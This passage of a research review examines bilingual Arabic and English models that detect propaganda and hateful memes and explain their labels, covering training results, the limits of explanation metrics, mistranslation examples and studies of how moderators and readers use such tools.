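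The last stage used memes without human labels. Kmainasi and colleagues ran the trained model five times on each meme in a large pool, with a different amount of randomness each time, and kept memes on which three or four of the five answers agreed. They drew 2,000 of these for each language. The model then wrote 16 answers per meme, and the label that more than half of them gave counted as correct. Matching this label contributed only 0.20 of the reward. Format and the two length rules made up the other 0.80, and METEOR was left out because there were no reference explanations.

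On ArMeme, macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612, the best result in the study, but the underlying change was small. Judging by the recall figures, the model found about five more of the 275 propagandistic memes and about three more in the two small classes, but got about six more of the ordinary memes wrong. Macro-F1 still rose because it weights all classes equally, so each meme in a small class affects the score more. The model still found only 41.8% of the propagandistic memes.

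On Hateful Memes, the vote barely changed accuracy, which went from 82.0% to 81.8%, but it lowered recall of hateful memes from 72.9% to 64.4%. That means about 64 more missed hateful memes and about 59 fewer false alarms, a tradeoff a moderation team would probably not want.

Kmainasi and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the unlabelled English memes came from other datasets, on misogyny, offensiveness and metaphor, while the Arabic ones came from the same kinds of sources as ArMeme. Second, with only two labels, a slight bias toward "not hateful" can win most of the votes and then reinforce itself. The two datasets differed in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

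The comparison with plain classifiers is also mixed. On Hateful Memes, the reasoning model beat both classifiers by four points of accuracy and explained its labels, but it had also been trained on finer labels that the classifiers did not see. On ArMeme, it scored 0.612 to Gemma's 0.597, though the two were tied before the majority vote. The Qwen classifier labeled 76.6% of the ArMeme images correctly, compared with 72.8% for the reasoning model, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about overall accuracy on Arabic memes and can do without explanations.

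### One model for news in two languages

For ProBel, Kmainasi and colleagues returned to news text and ordinary supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (2024) on Arabic and English together to decide whether a text is propagandistic, name the techniques using six broad categories or 23 narrow ones, and mark the spans in two output formats. The model also writes explanations with its labels.

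On the yes-or-no question, this model reached a macro-F1 of 0.763 in Arabic and 0.735 in English. GPT-5 (2025), which reasoned step by step but was given only instructions and definitions, scored 0.646 and 0.657. Some of that gap must come from the 38,530 training examples, which show more clearly than a definition how these particular annotators decided between yes and no.

Training on both languages mattered because training on only one lowered the model's score on the other. Training on English alone lowered its Arabic macro-F1 from 0.439 to 0.400, and training on Arabic alone lowered its English score from 0.683 to 0.607.

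The new model slightly outperforms PropXplain's explaining Llama on the same test sets, by 0.763 to 0.760 in Arabic and 0.685 to 0.675 on the original English set. The paper's comparison omits the Llama that gave only labels, which is still ahead in Arabic at 0.780 and level in English at 0.686. Plain classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B also come within a fraction of a point of the new model or beat it on the yes-or-no question. The gap is much larger for naming the 23 techniques in English, where the Llama classifier scored 0.392 and the explaining model 0.272 on micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all techniques. Explanations therefore still lower scores only slightly on the yes-or-no question, but a model that writes out its answers can fall well behind a classifier when it has to name the techniques.

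Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate chains of thought that GPT-5 had written with access to the correct annotations. The model scored 0.727 in Arabic and 0.668 in English, worse than with direct training in both languages.

They also tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that can see the correct answer. The published recipe caps how much any one token can contribute to the loss, at τ = 0.06. The tokens that spell out a wrong label often exceed this cap many times over, and above the cap a token has no effect on training, so the model learned almost nothing from its most important mistakes. Kmainasi and colleagues replaced the cap with a curve that flattens but never stops rising:

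min(ℓ, τ) became τ · log(1 + ℓ/τ)

Here ℓ is the token's contribution before any limit. With τ raised to 0.5, this increased the English macro-F1 of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.449 to 0.692, while the old cap at the same τ left it at 0.448. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B, trained directly, still did better.

Finding the exact spans remains hard. The bilingual model scored 0.411 in Arabic and 0.241 in English on an F1 measure that gives partial credit for overlapping spans if the technique is right. GPT-5 scored 0.218 and 0.180. The annotators found this difficult too. Their agreement with the final spans was 0.546 in Arabic and 0.535 in English on gamma, a measure on which 1 is perfect. The model does best on loaded language and fails almost completely on rare techniques. Fourteen techniques occur fewer than 20 times each in the Arabic test set, and the model scored zero on 11 of them even when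 it only had to name the techniques in a text.

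## What the explanations show and whether they help moderators

### The case for explaining a label

A moderator who sees only the label "hateful" on a meme can't tell whether the model based that label on a slur, a misread caption or a religious symbol. In MemeIntel, Kmainasi and colleagues argue that a written explanation helps users understand the decision and makes the system more reliable for them. They expect fact-checkers, journalists and social media platforms to benefit.

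Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *ExPO-HM*, a study of hateful memes, on how human annotators learn the job. Annotators study a policy manual that sets out the kinds of violation, rather than thousands of posts marked yes or no. They need to know which rule a meme breaks, and a yes-or-no label omits this.

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) focus more on ordinary readers in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*. People may see propaganda that matches their own views as neutral or factual. Marking a phrase as manipulative may not be enough to make them reconsider it, but explaining how the phrase works might be.

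Explanations could also help people analyse memes in languages they can't read. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model to explain Arabic memes in English for this purpose, though they think Arabic explanations convey cultural nuances more accurately.

All of these benefits depend on calibrated trust: trusting the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. An explanation that raises trust equally in both cases does harm when the label is wrong. In ProBel, Kmainasi and colleagues warn that propaganda detectors can mislabel content and that people could use them to suppress satire, legitimate criticism or political expression. They advise using the models to assist trained reviewers, especially for moderation or policy decisions with serious consequences.

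Even a perfect model would label some satire as propaganda. Under ProBel's rules, one propaganda technique is enough to make a sentence propagandistic, so a satirical column full of loaded language would qualify. The reviewer then has to decide whether the label is a good reason to remove anything, and an explanation of why the wording is loaded isn't enough to decide that.

### What the scores measure

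For MemeIntel, people also rated a sample of 100 explanations generated by the trained Llama models, on the same four criteria used for the reference explanations. The average ratings ranged from 4.15 to 4.74 for ArMeme and from 4.41 to 4.54 for Hateful Memes.

These scores are surprisingly high. On Hateful Memes, the small Llama model's explanations scored 0.26 to 0.44 points higher on every criterion than the GPT-4o explanations it was trained on. On ArMeme, its explanations scored 4.56 for plausibility, compared with 3.81 for GPT-4o's English explanations. The samples differ, which may account for some of the gap. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o had to justify the label the annotators had chosen, while Llama could produce whichever label was easiest to justify. Kmainasi and colleagues don't state whether the raters saw the model's label or the human one.

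Some of the high ratings almost certainly went to explanations of wrong labels. The model gets 27.9% of the ArMeme test labels wrong. Suppose the sample had the same error rate and every explanation of a correct label got a perfect 5 for plausibility. The explanations of wrong labels must then have averaged

(4.56 − 0.721 × 5) / 0.279 ≈ 3.4

If some explanations of correct labels scored below 5, the average for explanations of wrong labels was even higher. On the raters' scale, 3 means "moderately plausible" and 4 means "plausible". A moderator therefore can't treat a plausible explanation as strong evidence that the label is right.

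BERTScore and METEOR have a different weakness in that they partly measure style. In their 2026 study of hateful and propagandistic memes, Kmainasi and colleagues found that prompting nine models to reason first improved their labels on average but lowered their average BERTScore by 0.059 on Hateful Memes and 0.027 on ArMeme. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 had the best macro-F1 of all the models on Hateful Memes (0.719) but the worst BERTScore (0.470) and METEOR (0.072). Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that reasoning moved the explanations away from the concise style of the references.

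A model can also get a good similarity score while labeling memes badly. On ArMeme, the model trained with GRPO but no warm-up had a macro-F1 of 0.332 and a BERTScore of 0.711. The best model in the study had a macro-F1 of 0.612, but its BERTScore was only slightly higher, at 0.741. Explanations for opposite labels can share many words because both describe the same picture and paraphrase the same caption.

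Another problem with METEOR is that it was part of the GRPO reward. A higher METEOR score after that training shows that the model learned to match the references more closely, but it is weak evidence that the explanations became more useful.

Kmainasi and colleagues read too much into BERTScore in their error analysis for MemeIntel. They say a score of 0.873 for one correctly labelled meme shows the model's "high confidence", but BERTScore only compares the wording of two texts. The score can still fall when explanations contradict each other. It was 0.626 for the joke about a nationality and a species, which the model wrongly called hateful.

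Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable between papers. In Arabic, ProBel's explanations have a BERTScore of 0.664 and PropXplain's have 0.706, but the two teams computed the embeddings with different models, and Kmainasi and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly.

### Fluent explanations that go wrong

The MemeIntel team chose GPT-4o to write the reference explanations partly because, by their account, Wang and colleagues had shown in 2023 that advanced GPT models can write fluent and persuasive ones. A persuasive explanation is useful when the label is right, but it makes a wrong label harder to catch.

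One example in the 2026 study by Kmainasi and colleagues is an Arabic meme showing two wrestlers in exaggerated poses. The first wrestler's caption is about private schools, where you have to buy notebooks and books, cover them, and buy pens for the teacher, and the second's is about state schools, where buying books is optional. The human label is "not propaganda".

The Arabic word for "private" here is *al-ahli*, which is also the name of several football clubs. After the supervised warm-up, the model misread it as the name "Al Ahly" and the word for a state school as "The Government". Its output described the meme as mocking the contrast between Al Ahly's dedication to education and the government's neglect of it, in order to provoke criticism of government policy. The model labelled the meme propaganda and cited sarcasm and selective messaging as the techniques.

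The explanation is coherent and would support the label if its translation of the caption were right. An Arabic reader would spot the mistake immediately, but an English speaker who relied on the explanation would probably miss it, because they would have no other translation. This is a serious problem for the promise of access across languages, since the readers who most need the explanation are the least able to check it. A separate translation next to the explanation would give them some chance of noticing a conflict.

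After GRPO, the model correctly identified the meme as a comparison of private and state schools and labelled it correctly. Kmainasi and colleagues describe the original error as mistaking satire for manipulation and don't mention the mistranslation. They chose the example to illustrate an improvement, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

In another example, the model's label changes after the majority-vote training but the translation stays the same. A young man in an American flag hat tells his father that he is officially coming, and a man in traditional Arab dress replies that everyone is waiting for him. The human label is "propaganda". Before the training, the model described the meme as lighthearted, with no manipulative intent. Afterwards, it labelled the meme as propaganda that uses humour and family feeling "to influence perceptions and mock cultural dynamics".

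Both explanations read well, but neither helps a reviewer much in choosing between them. ArMeme's definition of propaganda requires an attempt to push the audience toward some goal. The explanation for "propaganda" includes no such goal, and neither does the GPT-4o reference. A reviewer could reasonably ask what the meme is meant to make people believe or do, and reject an explanation that leaves this out.

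A correct label can come with an incomplete reason too. One hateful meme pairs a photograph of a child with a visible medical condition with a joke that the parents are cousins. After the warm-up, the model described a baby with a "surprised expression" and labelled the meme harmless dark humour. After GRPO, it correctly labelled the meme hateful and gave the stereotype about inbreeding as a reason, but it described the child only as having a "distressed expression". The reference explanation also says that the meme mocks the child's condition. A moderator who looks at this photograph can see the condition that the model left out, whatever languages they speak.

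### Does the explanation reflect how the model decided?

People who ask a system for its reasons usually want to know what led to the decision. Faithfulness ratings don't measure this, because raters can judge whether an explanation is a good argument for the label but not whether the model used that argument. For example, a model might label a meme hateful because of a particular word and then write a sensible paragraph about the picture.

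In MemeIntel and PropXplain, the model generates the explanation after the label, so the explanation can't have influenced the label. It can still accurately describe how the model reached the label if the same internal processing produced both.

The 2026 study only partly changes this. Its model generates a private chain of thought before the label, but the explanation a moderator reads still comes after the label. Kmainasi and colleagues don't test whether that explanation agrees with the chain of thought.

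Kmainasi and colleagues had human raters evaluate the reasoning chains that GPT-4.1 wrote for training. On 200 samples from each dataset, the average scores were between 4.28 and 4.67. They use "faithfulness" differently here, to mean that the reasoning is grounded in what one can observe in the meme. They state that the scores concern the quality of the training material and do not measure how faithful the model's own reasoning is when it labels a new meme. ProBel leaves methods for evaluating the faithfulness of explanations to future work.

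Two other groups put the explanation before the decision. Afroz and colleagues criticise PropXplain's explanations as post hoc, since they come after the decision and don't guide it. Their method, ReCoT, has a language model reason about a news article and then extract the propagandistic spans. ReCoT generates new reasoning for each training article, using reasoning from other articles as examples, and keeps it only if the extracted spans overlap better with the human annotations. After 25 rounds, the reasoning it has kept serves as examples for new articles.

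On 1,266 Indian news articles, split between training and testing, ReCoT raised Mistral Small 3.2's average F1 for span overlap to 0.364, compared with 0.285 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 0.412 after fine-tuning. On an older English news collection, ReCoT reached at most 0.200, no better than prompting with a single example.

The gain on the Indian articles suggests that the selected examples help, but it is weaker evidence that a particular piece of reasoning caused a particular answer. The model generates the reasoning and the spans together, with some randomness, so the program may keep reasoning that accompanied an answer that was correct by chance.

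Afroz and colleagues also asked people to rate 20 pieces of reasoning from before the refinement and 20 from after it. Eleven evaluators rated the clarity "good" in 15% of cases before and 67% after. Nine experts, who had also annotated the dataset, judged whether the reasoning stuck to the intended propaganda technique, and the share rated "good" rose from 0% to 83%. The text clearly improved, but these ratings don't measure its effect on the decision either.

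Mei and colleagues get closer to the link between the two. Their model, ExPO-HM, writes an explanation and then decides, and they measure how certain the decision is once the explanation is there. The measure is called conditional decision entropy:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

x is the meme, e is the explanation and d is the decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the entropy is about 0.69 if the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.06 if it gives one answer 99%. Training rewards the model for being certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and slightly penalizes it for being certain and wrong.

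With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter version reached a macro-F1 of 81.1 out of 100 on Hateful Memes, compared with 78.4 without it. The same base model scored 75.0 when fine-tuned to give only labels. Explaining first therefore doesn't have to make labels worse, although it did in most of the simpler setups Mei and colleagues tried.

The certainty figures are less reassuring, because the model was typically almost certain of its decisions even when they were wrong. On the validation memes, average entropy was 0.019 for correct decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones. The model was therefore less certain on average when it was wrong, as it should be, but an entropy of 0.048 still corresponds to about 99% certainty.

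Low entropy also doesn't prove that the model based its decision on the explanation, because the model still has access to the meme when it decides. It may have chosen a label from the meme alone and then generated an explanation to match. A more direct test would keep the meme the same and replace the explanation with one supporting the opposite label. If the decision stayed the same, the explanation probably had little effect on it. Neither ExPO-HM nor ReCoT includes this test in its main experiments.

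Mei and colleagues asked people whether each decision followed from its explanation. It did in 100% of cases for ExPO-HM and 96% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. But the same people found ExPO-HM's explanations only moderately helpful for understanding why a meme was hateful or harmless, rating them 2.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. The ordinary model's explanations averaged 1.6.

### What happens when people use them

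The best evidence on how people use these tools comes from studies of news readers. Zavolokina and colleagues found in 2024 that a propaganda detection tool based on GPT-4 encouraged critical thinking and increased users' trust in automated systems. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), Hoferer, Jones and colleagues then tested whether the effect on critical thinking lasts.

They recruited 506 native English speakers with no background in media or political studies and assigned them at random to five groups. Three groups read one article with a browser extension that used GPT-4o to highlight propaganda and then a second article without it. The other two groups read only the second article, one of them after an overview of 14 propaganda techniques. A week later, 424 of the participants read a third article without any help. Questionnaires measured critical thinking after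 each article.

| Help | Participants | Returned after a week | Critical thinking compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 82 | |
| Overview of techniques | 103 | 86 | No significant difference |
| Highlights and explanations | 102 | 81 | Higher (p = 0.020) |
| Highlights and background information | 101 | 87 | Higher (p = 0.048) |
| Highlights, explanations and background information | 100 | 88 | Higher (p < 0.001) |

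The last column compares the tool users' scores for the first article with the other groups' scores for the second. The articles were similar in length and difficulty but covered different topics, so some of the difference in scores may come from the articles.

The advantage disappeared when everyone read a second article without the tool. The groups did not differ significantly on that article, and a week later there was still no consistent difference. People who had used the tool reported feeling more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. This is discouraging for media literacy, at least after a single use. It matters less for moderators, who could keep the tool open all day.

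The experiment also can't show how much the explanations themselves helped. Everyone who used the tool saw suspicious passages highlighted, and no group saw highlights alone. The group that got background information instead of explanations also scored higher than the control group, and Hoferer and colleagues found no significant difference between that group and the one that got explanations. The highlights may therefore account for much of the improvement over the control group.

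Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and colleagues, who found that structured explanations make social media moderators faster. ProBel's named techniques and marked spans are probably closer to a structured explanation than MemeIntel's paragraphs are. But a moderator can also approve a wrong label faster, so speed has to be weighed against accuracy. Afroz and colleagues warn that users may trust generated explanations too much and call for human oversight and expert checks.

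The QCRI papers don't measure this risk. Their raters score explanations but don't decide what to do with a post. A useful experiment would have moderators judge memes with only the model's label and with the label plus an explanation. It would include enough wrong labels to measure how often moderators accept them. It should also compare moderators who read Arabic with those who depend on the English explanation.

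Even a small increase in how often moderators accept wrong labels could matter. The best ArMeme model from 2026 mislabels 27.2% of memes, or 272 in every 1,000. If explanations raised the share of these errors that moderators accept from, say, 30% to 40%, moderators would accept about 27 more wrong labels per 1,000 memes.
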